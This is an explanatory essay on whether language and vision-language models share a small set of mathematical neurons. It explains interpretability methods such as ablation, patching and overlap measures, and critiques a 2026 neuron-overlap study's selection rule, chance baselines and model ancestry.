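# Is mathematical ability in language and vision-language models held by a small, shared set of neurons?

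## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the text that should follow, one piece at a time. It contains small computing units called neurons, about a hundred thousand in a small model and a few million in a large one. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, and one of its aims is to find the neurons responsible for a given ability. Mathematics is a popular test case because a sum has one right answer and researchers can easily generate thousands of sums. Several groups have reported that a small fraction of a model's units is responsible for much of its mathematical ability. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text, share more than half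 of the units that respond most strongly during multi-step problem solving.

Read together, these findings suggest a compact mathematical module that turns up in one model after another. That picture bundles four claims:

- The set is small. Performance on mathematics depends on a small fraction of the model's units.
- The set is specific to mathematics. Damage to it harms mathematics and mostly spares other abilities.
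- Different models share the set. The same units do this work in, say, a text model and a vision-language model.
- Text and image input share the set. One model uses the same units for a typed sum and for a picture of that sum.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. If every computation in a model passes through a few units, mathematics depends on those units, but so does everything else the model does. Two models can have the same important units because one began as a copy of the other, whatever those units do. The last two claims are easy to confuse. Even if a text model and a vision-language model use the same units for typed problems, the vision-language model may use different ones for photographed problems.

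### Neurons in a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. The model splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words and, in some models, whole numbers of up to three digits) and gives each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

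The first of a layer's two parts, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information moves between them, and the value is the information that moves. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", attention carries the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where the answer has to appear.

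The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, works on one position at a time, and it contains the neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, write its output as a sum over them. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that arrives from the residual stream and $m$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$, which determine what it responds to, and an output vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity. Training fixes $k_i$ and $v_i$, so from one input to the next only the activation $a_i$ changes. (Many recent models compute the activation as a product of two such terms. The sum keeps its form.)

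For example, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in Llama 3 8B, a text model from Meta, that activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Its output vector raises the logits of the number tokens in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but it also raises the logit of 170, so other neurons are needed to single out 158.

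### How a vision-language model contains a language model

Vision-language models commonly put an image encoder in front of a language model. As *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, an optional adapter layer maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for its tokens, and the language model processes image and text vectors in one sequence. The language model within this design is called the language backbone. Its neurons act on both images and text, so it makes sense to ask whether the same neuron helps with both.

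The backbone of Qwen2-VL-7B started from the weights of a text-only model, while Gemma 3's backbone had images in its training data from the beginning. This history matters for the claim that models share neurons, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. If neuron 12 and neuron 900 swap places, along with all their weights, the model behaves exactly as before. Neuron 12 in one model therefore corresponds to neuron 12 in another only if both models descend from the same weights. If they do, much of any overlap is inherited, and it is more interesting to measure how much of it survived later training and whether neurons important for mathematics survived better than the rest.

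### Four choices behind any count of "math neurons"

When researchers report that some percentage of a model is mathematical, that percentage depends heavily on each of four decisions they made beforehand.

Studies of this question have to choose a unit to count. A neuron usually means one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, a single term of the sum above. Cui and colleagues use the word for any row or column of an attention or feed-forward weight matrix, which is better called a projection unit. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) work with single weights in *Math Neurosurgery*. A percentage of one unit can't be converted into a percentage of another. For example, in a model whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, each neuron has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights, so 1% of the weights, spread evenly, would include some from every neuron.

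The question also needs a score that ranks the units, which can be based on any of three criteria. The first is that a unit's activation is high or frequent on mathematical text. The second is that its output vector promotes mathematical words by raising the logits of digits or of words like "cube". The third is that the answer depends on the unit, so that the model gets sums wrong without it. These criteria can pick out different units. A neuron that responds to digits in general fires on every sum, but also on every date and telephone number. One that promotes number words may matter for recipes and prices. The answer to a word problem can depend on a neuron that helps the model parse English questions, even though parsing English isn't specific to mathematics. Measures of how much a unit adds to the residual stream belong with the first criterion, since a large contribution need not change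 the answer.

The third decision is the threshold. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, keep the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and check that the pattern holds for cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%. Christ and colleagues tried eight cut-offs between 0.01% and 15% of the weights and reported the one that worked best. A fixed cut-off makes the set small by construction, so any finding is about how much of the ability depends on that set. Nikankin and colleagues, who study vision-language models, instead enlarge the set until it accounts for more than 80% of the model's performance, so its size is a result of the experiment.

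Finally, a percentage needs a stated denominator. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, 50 of them pass some test of being active on word problems, and 40 of those 50 promote number words. Those 40 are 80% of the active neurons but only 4% of all neurons. The denominator also matters in Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic study. They needed about 200 neurons per layer for each operation, roughly 1.5% of a layer, but they ranked neurons only in the middle and late layers. As a share of the whole model, the figure is about half that.

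### Switching units off and swapping their values

Ablation means switching a unit off and testing what the model then fails at. The experimenter sets the unit's activation either to zero or to its average over many inputs. Setting it to zero is cruder because it can push the residual stream into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. The arithmetic study runs "226 − 68 =" with one component's activation taken from "21 + 17 =" and measures how much the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises. A large change means the component carries information the answer depends on.

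Doing this exactly takes a separate run for every neuron and every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Han and colleagues illustrate it with the pair 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, whose answers are 101 and 102. Let $L$ be the logit of 101 minus the logit of 102 on the first prompt, and let $a_i$ and $a_i'$ be the activations of neuron $i$ on the first and second prompts. The estimated effect of patching neuron $i$ is

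$$(a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which $L$ changes when the activation changes slightly. If the activation is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is −0.6, meaning the swap would cut the lead of 101 over 102 by 0.6. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that $L$ changes linearly between the two activations, which it does not. Naganna and colleagues use it only to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, which they then patch one by one.

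The choice of the second prompt affects which neurons a study finds. A neuron that only detects that the problem is an addition would have the same activation on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so its score would be zero even if the model relied on it heavily. Pairs that differ in a single digit reveal neurons that distinguish one answer from another. A study that uses such pairs will therefore tend to find fewer neurons, and ones more specific to numerical values, than a study that switches neurons off.

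A circuit is a small set of components that together account for most of the model's behaviour on one task. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside it:

$$F = \frac{s(\text{circuit}) - s(\text{nothing})}{s(\text{full model}) - s(\text{nothing})}$$

where $s$ is a performance score and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.84, faithfulness is 0.64/0.8, or 80%. This tests whether the set is sufficient. The reverse experiment ablates the set and keeps the rest, which tests whether it is necessary. The fine print deserves a look in both cases, because "everything outside" often means less than it suggests. Naganna and colleagues, for instance, leave all attention heads and the earlier layers intact, so their faithfulness figures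 describe sufficiency within the late feed-forward layers.

A random control repeats the intervention on an equally large set of randomly chosen units, preferably from the same layers. Without one, a collapse after ablation may mean only that the model fails when it loses that many units of any kind. But a random control cannot establish specificity, which is the degree to which ablation harms mathematics and spares other abilities. Suppose ablating the chosen set takes mathematics from 80% to 10% and reading comprehension from 80% to 12%, while random ablation leaves both near 78%. The set is important to the model but not specific to mathematics. Measuring specificity requires scores on other tasks, and the result is always relative to the tasks chosen. Christ and colleagues compare with reading comprehension and general knowledge. Han and colleagues ablate the neurons for one of four domains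 (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning, social reasoning) and score the model on the other three. Their formal domain includes logic and computer code along with arithmetic, so a set specific to it could still be much broader than mathematics.

### Measuring overlap between two sets

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 100 units have 60 in common, their union has 140 units, so the overlap is 60/140, or 43%, even though each set contains 60% of the other. "More than half shared" is therefore a stronger claim when it refers to the union than when it refers to either set.

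Chance overlap depends on the size of the pool. Two random sets of 100 units drawn from 10,000 share one unit on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5%. If the pool had 200 units, they would share about 50, and the overlap would be 33% even with no shared function. Nikankin and colleagues correct for this in the vision-language study by subtracting the random overlap and dividing by the largest possible gain over it. In the toy case, this correction reduces the 43% overlap to (0.43 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 14%, if the pool has 200 units. With a pool of 10,000, the corrected overlap stays close to 43%.

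### What "mathematical ability" covers

Sums of two numbers are at the bottom of the range. Much of the neuron-level work studies these sums because the Llama 3 models represent every whole number below 1,000 as one token, so the answer appears in a single step and the experimenter knows exactly where to look.

The standard collection of school word problems is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 problems, 1,000 of them for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, a baker makes four batches of two dozen cookies and divides them equally among 16 people; the answer is six each. A bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. These problems were hard for models in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that, with fine-tuning alone, a model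 would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, more than fifty thousand times as many as their largest model had, to solve 80% of the problems. Leading models have since passed 90%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

For problems with pictures, the neuron studies use *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). It has 6,141 questions from 31 datasets, covering geometry diagrams, charts, function plots, puzzle figures and photographs, and sorts them into seven types of reasoning, from arithmetic to statistics. The best model in 2023 scored 49.9%, and human participants scored 60.3%. Those scores are now out of date. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) reviewed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. No model had reached 80% on 25 of them. Only two of those 25 were from before 2024, and neither tested mathematics.

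GSM8K and MathVista both test other skills along with mathematics. A model can fail a GSM8K problem because it misread the English, or a MathVista problem because it misread the chart. A model can also answer MathVista questions correctly without seeing the images. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 29.2% right this way, no doubt partly because more than half of the questions are multiple choice. A drop on either benchmark after ablation is therefore weaker evidence about mathematics than a drop on plain arithmetic, though it is more informative about the kind of problem people care about.

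Research mathematics is the most advanced level, and models reached it in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that, under the standard equations of fluid motion, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can grow without bound in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. An internal system produced the proof, which was formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. About 10,000 agents, copies of a model working in parallel with tools, took about 88 hours to find it. OpenAI has also reported that a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics produced a proof resolving the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry.

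The neuron studies are a long way from this. They need models whose weights researchers can inspect, and have used models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters on tasks ranging from adding two numbers to problems at roughly the level of school and college exams. A neuron that pushes an answer towards 158 may well also contribute when a model writes a long proof. But experiments on sums cannot show whether the ability to find the proof depends on a small set of such neurons.

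## How many neurons a language model and its vision-language relative have in common

The main evidence that different models share a set of mathematical units comes from five pairs of models that Cui and colleagues compared. Each pair consists of a text model with extra training in mathematics or reasoning and a vision-language model of similar size. For each model, they listed the units that had a large effect while it worked through problems, then counted the units on both lists. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, have 4,703 listed units in common. These make up 88% of one list, 83% of the other, and 74.5% of the 6,312 units on at least one list (the Jaccard overlap). How much this overlap means depends a lot on the criteria for listing a unit.

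### The detection rule

A unit counts as activated if removing it changes the model's output by at least a set amount on every probe input:

$$\lVert M(x) - M_{\ominus N}(x) \rVert_2 \ge \sigma \quad \text{for every probe input } x$$

Here $M(x)$ is the output embedding, the vectors the model computes from input $x$ before converting them into logits. $M_{\ominus N}(x)$ is the same output with the weights of unit $N$ set to zero. The double bars give the size of the difference, and $\sigma$ is the threshold. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and there are three probe inputs. A unit whose removal changes the output by 1.1 each time goes on the list. A unit with effects of 5.0, 4.0 and 0.9 does not, because 0.9 is below the threshold, even though its average effect is three times as large.

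Requiring a unit to pass on every input favours units that do something whatever the input is and excludes specialised ones. The Llama neuron that activates on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 would probably fail on the first probe without a number in that range. A unit that responds to the instruction at the top of the prompt, or to ordinary English grammar, could pass easily. Adding probes can only shorten the list, and the units that remain will tend to be more generic.

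The rule also measures how much the output changes, not whether the answer gets worse, so it belongs with the activity-based criteria.

Each probe input contains an instruction, a problem and the model's own worked solution, so the measurement covers both reading and solving the problem. The text models got word problems from GSM8K, while the vision-language models got geometry problems with diagrams from Geo3K. The two models in a pair therefore differ in their weights, the type of input they received and the kind of mathematics they were doing. Cui and colleagues call the shared units "modality-invariant", but in their comparison no model gets the same problem both as text and as an image. A high overlap under such different conditions could mean that the units are used for mathematics in general, but it could equally mean that they are used for every kind of task.

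### The cheaper version

Applying the rule literally would take a separate run of the model for every unit and every probe input, which is more than a million runs per input for a 7B model. Cui and colleagues instead computed the change at the output of the layer that contains the unit. For a feed-forward neuron $k$ this needs only one run, because the size of the change is a simple product:

$$\text{effect of } k = \lVert h_k \rVert \cdot \lVert v_k \rVert$$

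The vector $h_k$ lists the neuron's activations at all positions of the input, and $v_k$ is its output vector. If the activations on a three-token input are 3, 0 and 4, then $h_k$ has Euclidean length 5. If $v_k$ has length 0.5, the effect is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. This score does not depend on the direction of the output vector, so a neuron that raises the logit of the correct digit gets the same score as one that adds an equally long vector with no bearing on the answer.

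The effect of an attention value unit is the size of the content it contributes. The effect of a query or key unit is how much the movement of information between positions changes when that unit's coordinate is removed from the match between queries and keys.

This shortcut is reasonable as a first pass, but it misses cases where later layers cancel a large local change or amplify a small one. Effects also add up over positions, so longer inputs produce larger scores. In addition, the formulas measure an attention unit's effect before the attention part's final weight matrix, but a feed-forward neuron's effect after the feed-forward part's final matrix. If one threshold applies to both, the kind of unit with the larger natural scale will dominate the list, regardless of what the units do.

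The paper does not give the threshold or the number of probe inputs. Both affect how long the lists are, so short lists are not a finding in themselves.

### The five pairs

| Text model | Vision-language model | Shared units | Units on either list | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4,703 | 6,312 | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | Idefics3-8B | 5,069 | about 7,090 | 71.5% |
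| Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | InternVL2.5-4B | 2,967 | about 4,160 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,645 | about 3,870 | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 5,146 | about 10,720 | 48.0% |

Cui and colleagues report the shared counts and the percentages. The totals marked "about" follow from dividing one by the other.

They call the last pair "cross-backbone", meaning that the two models have different language backbones, and describe its 48% overlap as lower but still notable. But LLaVA-NeXT, the vision-language model with the "different" backbone, shares 5,146 units with the DeepSeek text model, slightly more than the 5,069 that Idefics3 shares with it. The percentage is lower only because the combined list is longer. If the DeepSeek list is the same in both comparisons, as it should be with the same probes and threshold, then LLaVA-NeXT has roughly 3,700 more units above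 the threshold than Idefics3. Input length alone could cause some of that difference, because effects add up over positions and models differ in how many vectors they make from one image.

### Most of the shared units are attention keys

In the Qwen 7B pair, the shared units are concentrated in the key matrices of nearly all layers, with a smaller number in the value matrices. They cluster before layer 6 and after layer 20. The InternVL pair has another rise from around layer 30 onward. The Idefics3 pair has a sharp peak in the first layer or two and a flat stretch from about layer 5 to layer 15. In every pair whose distribution Cui and colleagues plot, few of the shared units are feed-forward. They suggest that the early cluster handles "generic semantic parsing" and the late one high-level inference, but do not test this. If they are right about the early cluster, a good part of the shared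 set is not mathematical.

So most of the "neurons" in the headline figure are coordinates that help determine which earlier tokens a position takes information from, whereas the arithmetic studies examined feed-forward neurons.

The concentration is remarkable because key units are rare. The paper does not state how many units of each kind the model has, but its configuration settles this. The common ancestor of the 7B pair, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers with 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads each, according to the model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops these models. The team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the remaining dimensions: vectors of 3,584 numbers in the residual stream, 128 coordinates per key-value head and 18,944 hidden units per feed-forward layer. A copy of the text model's configuration file, Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*, has the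 same shape. That yields the following totals for the five kinds of unit in the study:

| Kind of unit | Per layer | In 28 layers | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3,584 | 100,352 | 8.4% |
| Key | 512 | 14,336 | 1.2% |
| Value | 512 | 14,336 | 1.2% |
| Feed-forward, input side | 18,944 | 530,432 | 44.6% |
| Feed-forward, output side | 18,944 | 530,432 | 44.6% |
| All | 42,496 | 1,189,888 | 100% |

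(The two feed-forward rows describe the same hidden neurons. Removing either a neuron's input weights or its output weights silences it, so one neuron can appear on a list twice.)

The 4,703 shared units are about 0.4% of the model's 1.19 million units, but they include a much larger share of its key units. If all of them were key units, they would make up a third of the model's keys, which most readers would not call a small module. The true share is somewhat lower because some of the shared units are value units and a few are feed-forward units.

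The architecture also gives a reason to expect key units near the top of the list. With 28 query heads and only 4 key-value heads, each key head serves seven query heads, so removing one query unit disturbs one head, while removing one key unit disturbs seven. If the seven disturbances are about equally large, the total is √7, or about 2.6, times as large as for a single head. In Cui and colleagues' formula, which is for a layer with a single head, corresponding query and key units have exactly the same effect, so the formula gives no reason for keys to outnumber queries on the list. The sharing of keys, which is unrelated to mathematics, probably explains much of the difference.

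### How much overlap chance would produce

The concentration also changes what counts as a high overlap. Adding the model-specific units (667 in one model and 942 in the other) to the shared ones gives lists of 5,370 and 5,645 units. If both lists were random draws from a pool of $P$ units, the expected number in common would be

$$\frac{5{,}370 \times 5{,}645}{P}$$

With all 1.19 million units in the pool, chance alone would give about 25 common units, a Jaccard overlap of 0.2%. The reported overlap of 74.5% is far above that. With only the 14,336 key units in the pool, chance would give about 2,115 common units, an overlap of 24%. With keys and values together, the chance overlap is 11%. These estimates are not from the paper, which does not compare the overlap with any chance level.

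The paper's text does not give the size of each list for the two 3B pairs. If the lists within a pair are about equally long, the same calculation gives a chance overlap of 21% to 24% from key units alone.

The observed overlap of 74.5% is far above chance even on the strictest of these baselines, though chance accounts for more of it than the 0.4% figure suggests. Nikankin and colleagues' correction for chance would reduce the overlap to about 67%.

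The estimates assume that a key unit is one of the 512 outputs of a key matrix, which is how the paper's appendix defines attention units. If the code counts the 3,584 inputs instead, the pool has 100,352 key units and the chance overlap is only about 3%. One label in the paper fits neither definition, because it refers to value unit number 2,378 in the first layer of a Qwen 3B model, where a value matrix has only 2,048 inputs and 256 outputs. This may be an error in a figure caption, but it is a reason to treat the exact counts with some caution.

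### Shared ancestors

Cui and colleagues infer "universal inference units that transcend architecture and training objectives" from the overlap between models that they regard as having different backbones. This would be an important result, because it would mean that models trained separately arrive at the same units for multi-step reasoning. But nearly all of their pairs are closely related models, so they are poorly suited to showing this.

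Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were both built from Qwen2.5. The Qwen team started the mathematical models from the Qwen2.5 base models (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*) and initialized the language backbone of Qwen2.5-VL with the weights of Qwen2.5 (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*). They then trained the mathematical model on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical data, and the vision-language model on about four trillion tokens of images and text. The vision-language model's backbone could change during this training, since the developers trained the image encoder, the adapter and the language model together in the second stage, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

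In both 3B pairs, the text model and the vision-language model also seem to be related. A table of the model family in OpenGVLab's *InternVL2_5-8B* lists Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the language part of InternVL2.5-4B. Its text partner is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct-Math-GRPO, where GRPO is a reinforcement learning method. The name suggests that this model was also trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, though a name is weaker evidence than a training report. The same text model is paired with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is also from the Qwen2.5 family.

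Idefics3-8B is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Idefics3 8B Llama3*. Cui and colleagues pair it with a language model for which they cite the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The language model is therefore presumably the 8B Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. DeepSeek's model is based on Llama-3.1-8B, according to Microsoft Azure's catalogue page, *Deepseek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-NIM-microservice*.

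In the cross-backbone pair, LLaVA-NeXT-8B is built on Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to Hugging Face's *llama3 llava next 8b hf*. The two backbones are therefore Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, successive releases of one model line at the same size. It is unclear from the model cards whether Meta started Llama 3.1 from Llama 3's weights. Cui and colleagues list the backbone of both Idefics3 and LLaVA-NeXT as "LLaMA3 (8B)", so it is hard to see why only one of them is a cross-backbone case.

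This pair cannot show that models with different architectures share units, because the shared set by definition includes only units with a one-to-one counterpart in the other model's backbone. A Llama model and a Qwen model have no such correspondence, so the method cannot count shared units between them.

A copied unit keeps its index, so the lists of a language model and a fresh copy of it would overlap by 100% on the same inputs. Further training then moves some units above the threshold and others below it. The 74.5% overlap between relatives is what remains of that complete overlap, not a rise from 0.2% or 24% that two models reached independently.

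The overlap is still useful to know about for anyone who wants to move weights from a text model into its vision-language relative, as Cui and colleagues go on to do. It shows that most of the highest-scoring units stayed in place through trillions of tokens of additional training on quite different data. The natural next measurement, which the paper does not report, would be the same list for the parent model, Qwen2.5-7B, before either kind of specialized training. If nearly all of the 4,703 shared units were on the parent's list, inheritance would be the obvious explanation. If many were absent from it and had appeared in both descendants, that would be evidence of convergence.

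A third possibility is that the index of a key unit has a meaning of its own. The coordinates of a key, unlike feed-forward neurons, have a natural order. These models represent word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of coordinates within each query and key at different fixed rates. A given coordinate in a head therefore has the same rate in every model with the same scheme, whether or not the models are related. If slowly rotating coordinates generally have larger effects than fast ones, two unrelated models could have many key indices in common for that reason alone. As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose only half of the key units, 7,168 of them, had effects large enough to be listed. Random lists of the observed lengths would then overlap by 62%, so a large overlap is weaker evidence of a relationship if the pool of realistic candidates is small. Breaking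 down the shared units by their position within the head would help to settle this.

### Models trained from different random seeds

To test whether separately trained models converge on the same neurons, an experimenter has to compare models that started from different random weights and match their neurons by what they do. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using GPT-2, a small model design from 2019. They compared five models of each size, with the same architecture and training data, so that only the random seed differed. They chose these conditions as the most favourable for finding shared neurons, to get a rough upper bound on sharing between models that differ in more than the seed.

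For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in another model over 100 million tokens of text. Some correlation will appear by chance among tens of thousands of candidates, so they computed a baseline by repeating the search after mixing the neurons in each layer of the second model with a random matrix. This approximately rotates the layer's activations, so they no longer correspond to individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its highest correlation, averaged over the other four models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

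In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this standard, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some respond to a particular letter, one to a preceding comma, and one to medical text. Another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. None of these functions is mathematical ability, although knowing which numbers are likely to be dates could affect it slightly.

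The 1.3% and 74.5% figures are not directly comparable. The first is the share of all neurons in the model whose behaviour is strongly correlated across models. The second is the overlap between two short lists of high-scoring projection units. A model could have few universal neurons overall and still have many among its most influential ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which would help them get on such a list. But universal neurons also activate less often than others in their layer, while a rule that requires a large effect on every input favours units that are always active. It's hard to say how these tendencies would balance out.

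In the experiment, most neurons had no close counterpart in separately trained models, even under favourable conditions. The models were far smaller than those in the overlap study, so the percentage may not hold for larger ones. Still, it is not safe to assume that neurons recur across models trained from different random seeds.

Two models could do mathematics in the same way even if their neurons don't match. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four ways in which models can be similar: they can compute the same function, use the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that do the same jobs. Only the last requires matching neurons. They cite earlier work which found that separately trained neural networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but different individual directions inside them. Two models could likewise represent a number in equivalent ways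 while spreading it over different neurons. If mathematical ability works this way, looking for shared neurons would miss a real similarity.

### The missing comparison with other text

Cui and colleagues used only mathematical probe inputs in the overlap study. Repeating the procedure with recipes, news reports or ordinary conversation is probably the easiest experiment that could change how one reads their result, because only the probe texts would need to change.

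Suppose the lists for recipes also overlapped by about 75% between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and contained mostly the same units as the lists for mathematics. Then the 4,703 units would be general-purpose units that both models inherited, and the overlap would provide no information about mathematics. If the recipe lists were largely different, the case for a mathematical set would be much stronger.

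The selection rule makes the first outcome more likely because it favors units with a large effect on every input. The concentration in attention keys also suggests this outcome. Neither is conclusive, since a unit can be active on all text and still matter more for mathematics than for anything else. Cui and colleagues instead use a separate test to connect the shared units with mathematics. They amplify units one at a time and class between 76% and 96% of them as mathematical, depending on the model.

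## What share of neurons counts as mathematical

Cui and colleagues class 96.3% of the units they tested in Qwen2.5-Math-7B as mathematical, along with 80.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 78.8% in Idefics3 and 76.4% in the Llama text model. A 2024 count in a model of similar size comes to about 0.03%. Most of this gap comes from which units each group counted in the total and how little a unit had to do to qualify as mathematical. The differences between the models are too small to explain it.

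### Ten tokens and a label

To score a unit, Cui and colleagues amplify its activation, let the model write, and collect the ten most frequent tokens in the output. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labels each token as related to mathematics or not, and the unit's score is the number of related tokens, from 0 to 10.

Amplification is a reasonable way to test what a unit does, because the change passes through all the later layers before it reaches the output. The paper's appendix defines a mathematical token, but it doesn't say how many of them make a neuron mathematical. The threshold could be one token in ten, or six. The published ratio could even be the average share of mathematical tokens rather than a count of neurons. The appendix also gives no ratio for randomly chosen units.

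Both omissions matter a great deal. Suppose a proportion $p$ of the collected tokens is mathematical whichever unit the experimenter amplifies, and treat the ten tokens as independent draws. The share of units with at least $k$ mathematical tokens is then

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{j=k}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{10-j}$$

If each token has a $p$ = 20% chance of being mathematical, the chance that none of the ten is mathematical is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. A rule of "at least one in ten" would label 89% of units mathematical even if no unit had anything to do with mathematics. A rule of "at least six in ten" would label 0.6% of them mathematical.

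| Mathematical tokens required | Units labelled if 20% of tokens are mathematical by chance | Units labelled if 40% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 89% | 99% |
| 2 of 10 | 62% | 95% |
| 3 of 10 | 32% | 83% |
| 4 of 10 | 12% | 62% |
| 5 of 10 | 3% | 37% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 17% |

The calculation also works backwards. If one token in ten is enough, chance rates between 13% and 28% would reproduce all four published ratios. If the rule requires six, between 66% and 80% of all the collected tokens must be mathematical, which would be a striking result unless random units do the same. (Real tokens are not independent, since a unit that promotes one digit probably promotes others. That would pull the 89% down and push the 0.6% up.)

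The chance rate is hard to guess, but it could easily be high. If the prompts are word problems, the output will be full of digits, equals signs and words like "total" whichever units the experimenter amplifies. Many single tokens are also ambiguous, because a hyphen can be a minus sign and "x" can be a letter. Amplifying a few hundred random units with the same prompts and labelling would measure the rate and take little effort. If 75% of them passed, the 76.4% for the Llama model would be almost meaningless.

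### What the word clouds contain

Cui and colleagues illustrate the procedure with word clouds, pictures in which the tokens a unit promotes appear larger the more often they occur. The appendix has six:

- A feed-forward unit in layer 7 of Idefics3 favours brackets, digits and simple operators.
- One in the first layer of InternVL2.5 favours numerals and operators.
- One in layer 21 of Idefics3 favours word fragments with mixed-case letters, hyphens and Greek characters.
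- A value unit in the Llama text model favours function words such as "the", along with number words.
- A feed-forward unit in the first layer of the same model favours full stops and closing brackets.
- A value unit in a Qwen 3B model favours topical words, for example from cryptography, and words that begin with "re-".

The first two look like units for mathematical notation. The punctuation unit and the cryptography unit do not look mathematical, and the other two are ambiguous. A lenient rule might still count nearly all six, because a closing bracket or a Greek letter can be read as mathematical. Six hand-picked examples can't establish a rate, but they do show that a unit that responds to commas can have a large effect during problem solving.

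None of the six is an attention key unit, although key units make up most of the shared set. A key unit affects which tokens the model attends to, so the words it promotes when amplified may depend heavily on the prompt. The odd label on the Qwen 3B value unit, number 2,378 of the first layer, also appears on two of the other units, each in a different model, so it is probably a captioning error.

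Cui and colleagues present the two Qwen ratios as evidence about the shared units. If the ratios cover only those units, both describe the same 4,703, of which about 4,529 are mathematical in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 3,781 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At least 748 units would then be labelled mathematical in one model but not in the other. Either these units do different things in the two models, or the mathematical model writes more mathematical tokens whichever unit is amplified. The second explanation, a higher chance rate, is quite plausible after a trillion tokens of mathematical training. In the Llama pair, by contrast, the vision-language model has a slightly higher ratio than the text model.

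### Dividing by the selected units or by the whole model

The 96.3% is a share of units already selected for their large effect on mathematical problems, so it does not measure how much of the model is mathematical. The 4,529 units are about 0.4% of the 1.19 million projection units in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Cui and colleagues report no ratio for the rest. The share for the whole model could be 0.4%, or 80% if the labelling rule is loose enough.

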